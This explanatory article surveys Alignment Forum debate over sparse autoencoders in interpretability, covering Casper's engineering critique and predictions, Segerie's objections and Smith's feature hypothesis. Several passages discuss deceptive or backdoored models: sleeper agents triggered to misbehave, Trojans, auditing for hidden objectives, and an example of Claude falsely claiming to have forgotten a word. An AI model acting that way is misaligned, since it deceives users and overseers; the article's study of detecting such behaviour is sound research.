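# Criticism of sparse autoencoders by interpretability researchers on the Alignment Forum

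## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what was it expected to do?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts that people can understand. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how neural networks arrive at their outputs. From 2023, many AI safety researchers worked on SAEs, hoping to see what a model represents before anyone has to trust it. Some of the sharpest criticism came from the same community, in posts and comments on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, and its sister site LessWrong. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had released a large public collection of SAEs the year before, made its research on them a lower priority.

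### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for every token, called an activation. In some layers, each number is the output of one neuron. Researchers usually can't understand the model by working out what makes each neuron fire, because many neurons are "polysemantic", meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Larger components are no easier to interpret. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that attention heads, which move information between tokens, are also polysemantic, and that some representations may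 span several layers.

The leading explanation is superposition. A feature is a property that the model represents, such as the text being French or a name belonging to a physicist. The hypothesis is that a model stores each feature as a direction in the space of activations, and that it stores more features than the space has dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly. A direction here is a fixed pattern of numbers that the model can add more or less strongly. The overlap causes interference, because one active feature looks like several others being slightly active. If most features are absent most of the time, they seldom interfere with each other.

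Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that superposition can occur in tiny networks trained to compress five invented features into two dimensions and then recover them. The networks kept only the two most important features when features were present most of the time, but stored extra ones at overlapping angles when features were rare. The researchers thought it "very unclear" how far this carries over to real networks. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) still describes superposition as a hypothesised cause of polysemanticity.

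Even without superposition, training can produce neurons that respond to unrelated inputs. Bricken and colleagues imagine a single on-off neuron and four equally common inputs, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model gets A right and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to about 0.7. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires on both. Because of this argument and failed attempts to train models without such neurons, the Anthropic team gave up on that approach and decided to decompose ordinary networks after training.

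### How an SAE takes an activation apart

If an activation is a sum of a few directions from a very large set, the task is to find that set and work out which directions are in use on each token. Mathematicians call this dictionary learning. The problem has far more unknowns than known values, and it is feasible only because nearly all the unknowns are zero. Stronger algorithms than the SAE exist, but Bricken and colleagues preferred the SAE because it can handle billions of examples and because they worried that a stronger method might recover information that the model itself cannot access.

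An SAE has two layers. The encoder multiplies the activation *x* by a matrix of learned weights, adds a learned constant (a bias) to each result and sets anything negative to zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

The output has one number for each latent, the SAE's basic unit, and there are many more latents than numbers in *x*. Each latent *i* owns a direction *d<sub>i</sub>*. The decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, each scaled by its strength, plus another bias:

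$$\hat{x} = b_{dec} + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Training adjusts all the weights so as to minimise a loss with two terms. With every direction scaled to length one, it is

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The squared term penalizes reconstruction error. The other term, the sparsity penalty, increases with total latent activity, and λ sets its weight. The autoencoder is trained without a list of concepts to look for.

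A toy example shows how the two terms conflict. Suppose activations have only two numbers and the SAE has three latents: a "French" latent with direction (1, 0), a "recipe" latent with direction (0, 1), and a "French recipe" latent with direction (0.6, 0.8). All biases are zero. A token from a French cookbook produces the activation (2.6, 4.3).

The encoder weights for the French latent are (1, −1), which gives 2.6 − 4.3 = −1.7, so ReLU sets it to zero. The weights for the recipe latent are (−2, 1), which gives −5.2 + 4.3 = −0.9, so ReLU sets that to zero too. The weights for the French-recipe latent are (0.6, 0.8), which gives 1.56 + 3.44 = 5. The decoder then returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). This differs from the true activation, (2.6, 4.3), by 0.4 in the first coordinate and 0.3 in the second, for a squared error of 0.25. With λ at 0.2, the penalty is 0.2 × 5 = 1 and the total loss is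 1.25.

The French and recipe latents, at strengths 2.6 and 4.3, would rebuild the activation perfectly, but their penalty is 0.2 × 6.9 = 1.38, so training favors the single, less accurate latent. If λ is lowered to 0.1, the total is 0.75 for the single latent and 0.69 for the pair, so training favors the pair. The concepts the SAE learns therefore depend partly on the researcher's choice of λ, and the loss doesn't measure what the model later does with French or recipes.

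Early papers used "feature" both for the SAE's units and for whatever the model represents. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) calls the learned directions "latents" to distinguish them from the model's features, which they may or may not match. Its SAEs use JumpReLU, a newer method that sets every latent below a learned threshold to zero and penalises the number of active latents instead of their total strength. Another variant, TopK, keeps only the *K* strongest latents.

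### Labels and measures

The latents in a trained SAE are unlabeled. To label one, researchers run a large amount of text through the model, collect the passages that activate the latent most strongly, and look for what they have in common. These top examples can make a latent seem more interpretable than it is, since many polysemantic neurons look consistent at their strongest activations but not at weaker ones. Bricken and colleagues therefore sampled passages from the whole range of activation strengths. An SAE can have thousands or millions of latents, too many for people to label by hand, so a language model writes the descriptions. A common test of a description is to have the language model use it to predict where the latent will activate on new text, then compare the prediction with the actual activations.

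For the SAE as a whole, three numbers recur:

- **L0** is the average number of latents active per token. Lower means sparser. In the cookbook example it is 1 for the French-recipe latent and 2 for the pair.
- **Reconstruction error** is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. Researchers often report it as a share of the activations' total variance.
- **Loss recovered** concerns the model's own job, predicting the next token. Researchers put the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activation, let the model carry on, and see how much its predictions suffer. They compare the damage with that from wiping out the activation altogether. An SAE that does a fifth of that damage has recovered 80% of the loss.

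The last two measures can give conflicting results. Lieberum and colleagues found that their SAEs left roughly similar shares of variance unexplained wherever in the model they were applied, but the damage to predictions was consistently larger for the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. They guess that a small error there disrupts everything the later layers compute. They also reported that there was no consensus on how to measure an SAE's quality reliably. None of the three numbers measures whether a person can understand the result, which was the purpose of using an SAE.

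### Probes, steering vectors and baselines

Researchers had other ways to find meaningful directions before SAEs. A linear probe is a simple classifier. To train one, researchers record the model's activations on texts with and without a chosen property, then fit a weighted sum of those activations that tells the two groups apart. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from activations to change the model's behavior. They often compute it by taking the average activation on one set of examples and subtracting the average on a contrasting set. Both methods take little compute, but researchers have to decide in advance what to look for.

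A probe can also mislead. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives the example of an image model that detects snouts, fur and eyes in the layer just before the one where it detects dog heads. A probe trained on the earlier layer will combine those features into an accurate dog-head detector, although the model has not built one yet.

In this debate, probes and steering vectors mostly serve as baselines, the simpler or standard methods that a new method is expected to outperform. For example, an SAE that detects 90% of harmful requests would be impressive if a probe detected only 70%, but there would be little reason to use it if a probe detected 95% with much less compute.

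### From a one-layer model to a production model

Anthropic's first big result came in October 2023. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, and closely studied one SAE with 4,096 latents. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. No single neuron did anything similar. One author rated latents and neurons without knowing which was which, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. The median neuron scored 0, which meant the author couldn't even guess what it represented, and the median sample from a latent scored 12.

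That SAE recovered 79% of the loss, and one with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. The authors advised taking these figures with "a significant grain of salt", partly because they expected recovering each further bit of loss to take more latents than the last. To check that the latents reflected what the model had learned, they also trained an SAE on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. Many of that SAE's latents each fired on one particular token, and the authors could make little sense of the others.

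A one-layer model is very weak, and the worry was that the method would not scale. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues answered it in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024) by training SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was selling at the time. On a typical token, fewer than 300 latents were active, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance.

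The best-known latent fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, though the team had trained the SAE on text alone. When the researchers held it at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the bridge. Another latent fired on bugs in three programming languages but not on typos in English prose. Setting it far below zero made the model predict the output of buggy code as if the bug were not there. Other latents represented deception, flattery and biological weapons. The team warned against reading much into those, since a model can represent lying without itself lying.

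Templeton and colleagues also compared latents with a baseline for a few concepts, building probe directions from the same handful of examples that had led them to the latent. They could not interpret any of the probe directions from the texts that activated them, and steering with most of them did not work. The comparison covered only cases with few examples, and the researchers left open whether the latents' advantage would matter in practice.

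Claude's weights are private and training SAEs takes a lot of computing power, so outside researchers had few SAEs to study until DeepMind released Gemma Scope in August 2024. Lieberum and colleagues trained more than 400 SAEs, with over 30 million latents in total, covering every layer of two open Gemma 2 models and some layers of a third. This took over a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepMind's later release for the Gemma 3 family.

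### What people hoped for

People had several different hopes for SAEs, and it helps to keep them apart, because evidence against one may leave another untouched.

The most ambitious hope was for a complete list of a model's concepts. Elhage and colleagues argued that enumerating every feature would be a big step towards showing that a network will not do certain things, and towards catching dangers that nobody had thought to test for. Olah described the aim as being able to claim that "a model will never lie", but called the idea vague and highly speculative. Forum posts call it "enumerative safety", including *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, which criticises it. Even a complete list would not be enough for the argument. A model that understands the world must represent deception to understand novels, so finding a deception feature proves little. Elhage and colleagues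 suggested the subtler claim that no such feature takes part in particular circuits.

The list of features found in Claude 3 Sonnet was far from complete. The model could name every London borough, but the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of them. Templeton and colleagues thought they had probably found orders of magnitude fewer features than the model had, and that finding the rest with current methods would take more computing power than it took to train the model.

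A more modest hope was that each latent would track a crisp concept, firing when the concept is present, staying silent when it is absent, and having the expected effect when someone increases its activation. Researchers could then monitor a model for a particular concept or edit its behaviour predictably. This requires each latent to match its label, though the list need not be complete. Even the showcase Arabic latent missed the common prefix "al-", where a different latent fired instead.

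SAEs were also expected to help with discovery, since they might find concepts that researchers hadn't thought to train a probe for. Sharkey and colleagues point out that networks can solve problems in ways no person would think of. One small model had learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) with Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. Templeton and colleagues give a small example of discovery with an SAE. They told Claude to forget a word, which it cannot do, and it claimed to have done so. Among the latents active just before the answer, they noticed one for inner conflict. When they increased its activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget.

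Finally, SAEs were expected to lead to better practical tools. Lieberum and colleagues mention detecting and fixing hallucinations, debugging unexpected behaviour and preventing deception by autonomous agents. These are the uses for which SAEs can be compared most directly with baselines. A company that wants to catch harmful requests has no particular reason to care whether its detector also reveals the model's true concepts. An SAE could do worse than the baselines at such tasks and still be good for discovery, or do better while missing half of the model's concepts, which would make it no help to enumerative safety.

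### Where the argument took place

The Alignment Forum opened in 2018 as a place for researchers to discuss how to keep very powerful AI systems in line with human values. The team behind LessWrong, an older and broader web forum, built it and runs it, and the two sites share a database. Every post on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong, and members can promote LessWrong posts in the other direction. In MIRI's *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018), the designers explained the link as a compromise: specialists could talk at a high level while newcomers still had a way in. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an AI safety research group.)

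The AI Alignment Forum has a narrow membership. According to its 2021 *Welcome & FAQ!*, some 50 to 100 people could post without review, all of whom worked at organisations such as DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI or with people there. Anyone else could submit a post, which appeared on LessWrong immediately while the forum took up to three days to accept or reject it. Readers' votes and comments provide much of the evaluation that referees provide at a journal. In an early survey, 34 users rated their interest in informal discussion of research methods, and of why people pursue one agenda over another, at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 4.2 for new machine-learning research.

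## What did the engineering critique ask interpretability to prove?

The engineering critique is older than the first SAE results. Stephen Casper began posting *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* on 9 February 2023, eight months before Anthropic published its SAEs for a one-layer model. He planned twelve posts but wrote fifteen, numbered EIS I to EIS XV. That May, Filan (2023) interviewed Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, about how to tell whether interpretability is making progress.

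In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (scasper, 2023), Casper noted that engineers hardly used interpretability tools, even though one dataset already listed 5,199 papers on the subject. He thought that AI safety is at its core an engineering problem, so interpretability research meant to help with it should produce things that work on real systems. He said the research was not very productive and might stay that way, but admitted phrasing this as bait and went into detail in the following posts.

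### The parable of the two researchers

In 2015 a Google image app labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. Casper imagined two researchers trying to fix it. Alice, an expert in mechanistic interpretability, finds neurons and weights that seem to process human and gorilla faces after enormous effort, and she publishes an explanation backed by five kinds of evidence. When someone edits the model as her explanation suggests, it starts labelling gorillas as humans, because the explanation was slightly wrong. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, looks through the training data, notices that it contains very few Black people, and suggests retraining on a more representative set. That mostly solves the problem, with no side effects.

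Casper invented the story, so it isn't evidence that Alice's approach fails in general, and he said her work might still prove useful later. He used it to introduce the rule that different methods should be judged by the same standard. If the goal is to fix a classifier, a circuit diagram should be judged against retraining, searching for inputs that break the model, and reading the dataset, with no extra credit for being difficult or interesting. Casper also listed useful things that researchers had already done without studying circuits, and asked readers how impressed they would be to hear that mechanistic researchers had done them, since being more impressed would mean applying a different standard.

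One commenter pointed out that Google's actual fix, at least as of 2018, was to stop the app from labelling anything as a gorilla. That is cruder than Bob's solution, and it shows a weakness in judging methods by whether the problem goes away, since the embarrassing label disappeared even though the model had learned nothing. Safety researchers worry most about faults that nobody has noticed yet, and this test can't be applied to those.

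Casper proposed inserting Trojans into networks and seeing which interpretability tools could find them. A Trojan is a hidden flaw that makes a network misbehave when a particular trigger appears. He argued that finding one is technically very similar to finding a model that is secretly waiting to betray its users. He had helped build a benchmark of this kind, which he discussed with Filan.

### Four complaints

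In the sixth part, Casper applied the rule to the best-known mechanistic work of the time, most of it on image classifiers and small language models. His first complaint was cherry-picking. A common technique generates an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron, and a 2017 paper by Olah and colleagues opened with some very clear examples. Casper compared them with random images from a public collection, which were much harder to interpret. He admitted that he too put his best pictures at the front, but objected to resting the argument on them. A big network has so many neurons and weights that a patient researcher will eventually find a few that fit a neat explanation, and a 2020 paper on circuits did not correct for the number of explanations tried. Rewarding the best examples also steers the field towards methods that do well in the best case, while safety depends on the average and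 worst cases.

Casper also objected to toy tasks. Researchers tended to study problems that a person could solve with a short program, which made it easy to guess what the network was doing. But nobody needs deep learning for such problems, and Casper expected the failures of advanced systems to be much less tidy. The modular-addition network doesn't fit his objection well, because its method was far from obvious. He granted that the work on it left little doubt about how the network worked.

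The explanations also took a great deal of expert labour, and Casper saw no way for this to scale. He thought automatically generating hypotheses was the only mechanistic work that the safety community should prioritise. A commenter thought this set the bar too high, and that it would be enough for human labour to grow far more slowly than the network, for instance with the logarithm of its size. SAEs later addressed part of the complaint, because finding and labelling latents is largely automatic, but a list of labelled latents does not explain how the model computes anything.

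Casper's most important complaint was that nobody had used these methods to do a useful job better than the alternatives. He proposed three kinds of test. A researcher could use an interpretation to predict how a model will handle unusual inputs, to change its behaviour by editing it, or to replace it with a simpler program that does the same work. He did not accept evaluation by intuition, and he objected when Anthropic researchers judged a network more interpretable because people found it easier to come up with explanations of its neurons. The same objection applies to the blind ratings that Bricken and colleagues later gave to latents and neurons. The ratings show that latents make more sense to a reader, but not whether this helps an engineer.

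Casper trained two small networks, an image classifier and a one-layer transformer, and challenged mechanistic researchers to recover the rule each network used to assign labels. He conceded that this was another toy problem, but this time the researchers solving it would not have chosen it themselves. He didn't object to exploratory work, but he wanted it to take up less of the field's effort and wanted researchers to say clearly when they were exploring.

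### Should a young field get more time?

The most common defence was to ask for patience. One commenter compared interpretability to early electric cars, which were worse than petrol cars in every way except their theoretical promise, and which people were right to judge gently. The comparison supports Casper about as much as it counters him, because buyers could check an electric car's range and price each year to see whether it was catching up, and Casper was asking for similar measures of progress in interpretability.

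Ryan Greenblatt, who worked at Redwood Research, made a more careful version of the point in the comments on Casper's first post. He gave two reasons why a field might have no useful tools yet. Researchers might have a clear plan in which the tools come late, so others could check whether the work is on schedule. Or they might be following a rough intuition, which could still be a reasonable bet but makes progress hard to judge and could lead to a very poor use of resources. Greenblatt thought the second reason was very common. Casper replied that he knew of no post that set out a plan of the first kind in any detail.

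Neel Nanda, who later led the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, offered a partial explanation for the lack of tools in early 2023. He said researchers could not get far with the circuits of language models until they understood superposition, which was why Anthropic's team was working on it. Another commenter added that superposition almost entirely blocked the usual approach in realistic models. If superposition had been the obstacle, then SAEs, as a method for undoing it, should eventually lead to tools that beat the alternatives.

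Sceptics could also accept the case for patience. In the debate *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant thought current work was far from useful and failed to explain much of what models do, but still warned against being confident that a new field won't work. Methods can become useful as they slowly get more powerful, and the early dictionary-learning results had made this participant somewhat more hopeful. But the case for patience included no date by which the tools should appear. In 2024 Casper tried to make the question more precise with forecasts.

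### Ten predictions about one paper

On 5 May 2024, Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper, each with a probability. *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, on the prediction-market site Manifold, reproduces them in full. Several involve fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further to change its behaviour).

| | What the paper might do | Probability | Done? | Points |
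|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Have people judge whether the inputs that activate a latent make sense together | 99% | Yes | +0.01 |
| 2 | Turn hand-picked latents up or down and watch the effect | 95% | Yes | +0.05 |
| 3 | Give a hand-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | +0.20 |
| 4 | Fine-tune the model through its SAE and beat standard low-cost methods | 20% | No | −0.20 |
| 5 | Show that running a model through its SAE removes abilities that the SAE never saw in training | 20% | No | −0.20 |
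| 6 | Find and fix a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data | 25% | No | −0.25 |
| 7 | Find and fix a new fault that was not in that data | 5% | No | −0.05 |
| 8 | Use the SAE to flag abnormal inputs without any examples of them | 15% | No | −0.15 |
| 9 | Train the model to withstand harmful disturbances to its latents | 10% | No | −0.10 |
| 10 | Make edits that nobody picked to suit the SAE | 5% | No | −0.05 |
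| | **Total** | **3.74 expected** | **3** | **−0.74** |

Researchers had already done things like those in the first three rows, and Casper said that none of these would show an SAE to be competitive with other techniques. For several of the remaining rows, he named the competing technique. An SAE that flags abnormal inputs would have to beat an autoencoder without the sparsity. An SAE that removes a harmful behaviour would have to compete with screening the training data, and he doubted that it would.

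*Scaling Monosemanticity* came out on 21 May, and Casper graded it against his list the same day in *EIS XIII* (2024). He credited it with the first three items. He counted latents for things such as deception and dangerous content towards the third item but not the sixth, because Anthropic had not shown that using them could remove a harmful behaviour as well as other methods could. He praised the experiments but wrote that the paper had fallen short of his expectations.

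His scoring rule gives the paper 1 − *p* points for doing something to which he had assigned probability *p*, and takes away *p* points if it does not. The first three items earned 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.26 points, and the seven misses cost 1.00. If *N* is the number of things done, the whole sum reduces to

$$S = \sum_{\text{done}} (1 - p_i) - \sum_{\text{not done}} p_i = N - \sum_i p_i$$

or 3 − 3.74 = −0.74. The score is the number of things the paper did, minus the number Casper had expected.

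Every one of Casper's forecasts was on the right side of 50%, but the paper still did less than he expected. The probabilities he gave the seven unlikely items add up to exactly 1, so he expected the paper to achieve about one of them, without being able to say which, and it achieved none. Similarly, someone who rolls a die six times should bet against a six on each roll but still expect one six overall.

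If the seven were independent, the chance of missing them all would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about one in three. They were probably not independent, because a team that sets out to compare its method with baselines will tend to do so several times, while a team with other priorities may not do so at all. That makes a complete miss even more likely, so by Casper's own probabilities the result was a mild disappointment. It is also weak evidence about what SAEs can do, since a paper that leaves out an experiment has not shown that the experiment would fail.

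The rule also gives every item the same weight. Doing an item rather than skipping it changes the score by one point, whether the item is asking people to look at some examples or repairing a fault that nobody knew about. The table is more informative than the total because it shows that Anthropic did every item that shows what an SAE contains, but none that shows an SAE is better than another tool.

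### Was the standard fair?

One commenter on *EIS XIII* asked why steering did not count as a practical task, since Anthropic had changed Claude's behaviour by amplifying latents. Casper answered that this was "under a streetlight", meaning that the researchers had searched where it was easiest. They had found promising latents and then shown what those could do. He wanted them to start from a list of edits that someone else had drawn up, such as the one Meng and colleagues used in 2022 to test a model-editing method, and to compare the results with other techniques. He accepted that a fair comparison would be difficult, because an SAE needs so much computing power before the first edit.

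Others defended Anthropic's choice of experiment, arguing that only a company with a large model could test whether SAEs scale and that independent researchers could run some of the missing tests themselves. This seems right as a defence of the paper, but it doesn't show whether SAEs are useful.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I am the Golden Gate Bridge* (2024), called Casper's post a useful corrective for people who had got carried away, but thought it held Anthropic's paper to an unreasonable standard. Mowshowitz wrote that Casper was asking whether the technique beats its competitors, while Anthropic was asking whether it works and what it can do. He saw no sense in holding the paper back until it could answer both questions. He also rejected Casper's suggestion that the research might be "safety washing", meaning work that mainly makes a company look responsible.

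Mowshowitz expected most of the seven missing achievements within a year. Manifold's question on whether at least eight of the ten would be done by late May 2025, for a model about as good as Claude Sonnet, resolved to no. That doesn't quite refute him, because four more achievements would have been most of the missing seven but would have brought the total only to seven.

The two also disagreed about item 7, which Casper thought would be the most impressive. His example was using an SAE to expose a sleeper agent, a model that behaves well until a trigger appears, without training the SAE on any examples of the bad behaviour. Mowshowitz objected that no such SAE could exist, since any large collection of human text is full of deception. If so, the test needs a narrower definition. Researchers could exclude the trigger and the behaviour it sets off from the SAE's training data, even if they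 can't exclude all deception.

### Five tiers of rigour

By October 2024, Casper was more hopeful. In the fourteenth part of *The Engineer’s Interpretability Sequence* he asked whether mechanistic interpretability was about to become practically useful, and sorted research into five tiers:

1. **Pontification.** Researchers look at some results and announce what they mean.
2. **Basic science.** They use an interpretation to make a prediction, usually a simple one, and the prediction holds up.
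3. **Streetlight or toy demos.** They carry out a useful type of task, but on a small problem or one chosen to suit the tool.
4. **Useful engineering.** They do a useful task in a way that no other technique can, or can match.
5. **Net safety benefit.** The tool does more to reduce the risks from AI than to make AI more powerful.

He put several recent results high in the third tier, including SHIFT, which used SAE latents to remove a gender bias from a small classifier, and the version of Claude altered to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge, though he wished Anthropic had tried to make a model forget something instead. He thought researchers had only just reached the fourth tier, in 2023 work by Schut and colleagues, who extracted unfamiliar concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to strong players, who found them useful.

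The fifth tier covered a new worry, that a tool could outperform all its competitors and still leave the world less safe if companies used it mainly to build stronger models. Casper expected the technique to favour defenders, because removing an ability from a model should be easier than adding one. But he had little confidence that the leading companies would use it only for defence. He wondered whether he had spent too much time on the failures of interpretability and too little on what would happen if it succeeded.

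He also made eight new predictions about the next SAE paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, all of which required a fair comparison with the best alternative. He gave a 60% chance to finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data, up from 25% in May, and 15% to doing so for a behaviour that clearly was not. He gave 20% each to finding new attacks on a model and detecting abnormal inputs, 15% each to fine-tuning through the SAE and making arbitrary edits, and 10% each to two kinds of training or protection against harmful behaviour. He thought forecasters were too pessimistic in giving SAEs a 63% chance of beating baselines on a downstream task within a year.

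Rohin Shah, of Google DeepMind, objected to the words "the next paper". He said that if his team got good results on any one of the eight, it would probably write a paper about it without waiting for more. Its next paper might also test SAEs as science, report a negative result, or describe a use not on the list. The eight probabilities added up to 165%, and Shah thought the total should be well under 100%, at least for a paper from DeepMind. What counts as one paper depends on what a team finds convenient to publish, so he advised Casper to predict what would happen by a certain date.

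Casper replied that expecting 1.65 items from a paper did not seem crazy to him, but he promised not to complain too much if the next one did a single thing really well. Another commenter, who read him as meaning the next *big* paper, agreed with Shah about dates, since a forecast about the next big advance means very little if the advance can come at any time. Shah's objection also applies to the May score, because a company that spreads four results over four papers would look worse under Casper's rule than one that publishes them together. The objection is weaker there because Casper was writing about a paper that Anthropic was about to release.

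The fifteenth part, from 2025, is titled *A New Proof of Concept for Useful Interpretability*. The title most likely refers to *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, which studied whether investigators can discover that a model has unwanted objectives. Such an investigation starts with a safety problem and then looks for tools, which is the order Casper had been asking for. "Proof of concept" is still cautious wording, since in May 2024 he had used it for the third item on his list, the last one that fell short of showing SAEs to be competitive.

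### Would success be worth the effort?

Casper wanted interpretability to become useful, but Charbel-Raphaël Segerie doubted that it was worth so much effort even if it did. He began *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) by rereading Casper's sequence. He then went through a list of twenty ways Nanda had suggested interpretability might reduce the risks from AI, and disagreed with most of them. His general rule was that anything someone wants to do with interpretability is probably better done without it.

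Segerie's main example was deception, since catching deceptive models was the usual reason for doing interpretability research. He guessed that if DeepMind announced it had caught a GPT model deceiving people, it would probably have done so by ordinary prompting. He also cited AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger's list of eight levels of interpretability, in which only the top two offer any means of dealing with deception. Segerie thought the field had reached the second level from the bottom. He also thought the first dangerous models would have to write out much of their reasoning in English, and that reading it would be far easier than decoding activations.

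He thought listing a model's features was a hopeless route to safety. The dangerous properties of a model are broad abilities, such as hacking or awareness of its own situation, and these may come from combinations of parts that are harmless on their own. Situational awareness, for example, draws on knowledge of the date and the user's needs, and deleting that knowledge would make the model worse at its job. Researchers had already tried labelling all the neurons in vision models, and he saw no sign that this had changed how anyone made those models safer.

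Segerie also raised drawbacks of interpretability that Casper's early posts mostly left out. Understanding models better might help companies build stronger ones, and a partial explanation might give people a false sense of control. Segerie also thought interpretability attracted too many newcomers. In June 2023, fourteen of the sixteen final projects on ARENA, an AI safety training programme, were about interpretability. Segerie wanted more of these people to work on governance, tests for dangerous abilities, or slowing AI development.

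One commenter replied that some of Segerie's arguments would apply to any technique for building aligned models, so they gave no reason to prefer another kind of alignment research. The commenter suspected that Segerie was really aiming for a very long pause in AI development, and wished he had said so in the title. Segerie largely accepted this, though he thought most alignment work mattered less than governance, which received less funding. Readers who expect a long pause to fail can therefore reject his conclusion about where people should work and still accept his claims about detecting deception.

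One commenter, by contrast, thought Segerie had been too kind to mechanistic interpretability, arguing that it could never make very powerful AI safe and that companies would use it for publicity in the meantime.

Segerie later reviewed his claims and retracted some. He said SAEs had worked much better than he expected and that he had been too confident in dismissing the idea of listing a model's features. He also thought he had been wrong about the danger of publishing the research. In 2023 he had doubted that anyone could learn new strategies by studying a chess program's internals. He now called the AlphaZero work "very cool", though he saw it as a detailed study of the program's behaviour with some help from its internals.

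He stood by the claim he shared with Casper, and still could not name a mechanistic technique that did a practical job better than standard methods outside toy problems. He also expected SAEs to fail a version of the sleeper-agent test. He predicted that if researchers train an SAE only on text that does not trigger the hidden behaviour, they will not find a latent for deception. He conceded that this test might be slightly unfair, for much the same reason Mowshowitz had given.

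Another commenter on the 2023 post agreed that it makes little sense to call a single feature dangerous, but argued that features could still be worth studying. Understanding transistors isn't enough to understand software, yet it would be odd to conclude that nobody should study transistors. The same commenter suspected that the behaviours that matter for safety might occur at a level comparable to the nervous system, while researchers were still working out the equivalent of biochemistry. In that case, SAEs could describe the lower level well and still miss what safety researchers are looking for.

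## Do models think in the features that sparse autoencoders look for?

An SAE rebuilds each activation from a few directions, which explains the model only if the model itself uses those directions. Two posts argued that it might not. In *The "strong" feature hypothesis could be wrong* (August 2024), Lewis Smith, who worked on SAEs in Google DeepMind's interpretability team, doubted that a model's knowledge always takes the form of directions. In *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (January 2025), written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq argued that even where knowledge does take that form, an SAE may pick the wrong directions.

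### The weak claim and the strong claim

Models represent some concepts as directions. Smith called this the weak version of the linear representation hypothesis and thought it well supported, since researchers had found many such directions and changed models' behaviour by adding or removing them. The strong version is that models represent everything this way, so all of their computation consists of operations on directions. Finding more directions with an SAE is poor evidence for the strong version, because an SAE returns directions whatever the model is doing.

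Smith thought work on SAEs also relied on the assumption that each direction has one meaning, which a person can understand without looking at the rest of the model. That assumption could be false even if the strong version is true. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times uses a counter to track the repetitions, but the counter corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a direction in a language model works as a counter, researchers will learn little about it by reading the texts that activate it.

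If both hold, a large enough list of labelled directions describes the model completely. Smith called this combination the strong feature hypothesis. He didn't know how many researchers would defend it outright, but he thought plans such as enumerative safety depended on it.

Smith also doubted that the world divides neatly into simple concepts. "Dog" might be one concept or a bundle of breeds, and an SAE with more latents can always divide it further, until the SAE has one latent for every training example. He compared this to a Jorge Luis Borges story about a man with a perfect memory who gives every number its own name and can't see why that is the opposite of a number system. Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude had orders of magnitude more features than they had found, but some of the missing features may have been combinations of known ones.

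A latent's meaning can also depend on where the model uses it. In a study of how small models handle relative clauses, Smith had found latents that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural. The texts that most strongly activated these latents suggested a narrower meaning, so anyone who labelled them from those texts would have missed their role in the circuit.

### What a chess program knows without representing it

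Smith took his main objection from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's essay *Styles of Mental Representation*. An explicit representation is a part of a system that stands for something, like a cell in a spreadsheet. Dennett argued that a system can also have tacit knowledge, meaning that it reliably follows a rule although no part of it stands for that rule.

Suppose a chess program chooses a legal move by consulting an internal copy of the board. It still has to work out which moves are legal on the copy, which is almost the same problem as finding them on the original. If it looks up a stored rule about knights, something has to apply that rule, and if applying it takes another stored rule, something has to apply that one too. At some point the program must rely on circuits that move knights correctly without containing a statement of how knights move.

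The regress shows that some knowledge must be tacit, but not how much. The tacit knowledge might be limited to trivial steps, such as comparing two numbers, and then a list of features would leave out very little. Smith used another chess example to argue that important knowledge can be tacit too. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. If it prefers a move because a search 200 moves deep gave that move the better expected result, researchers can find the variable that records the preference, but the reasons for it may not be stored anywhere.

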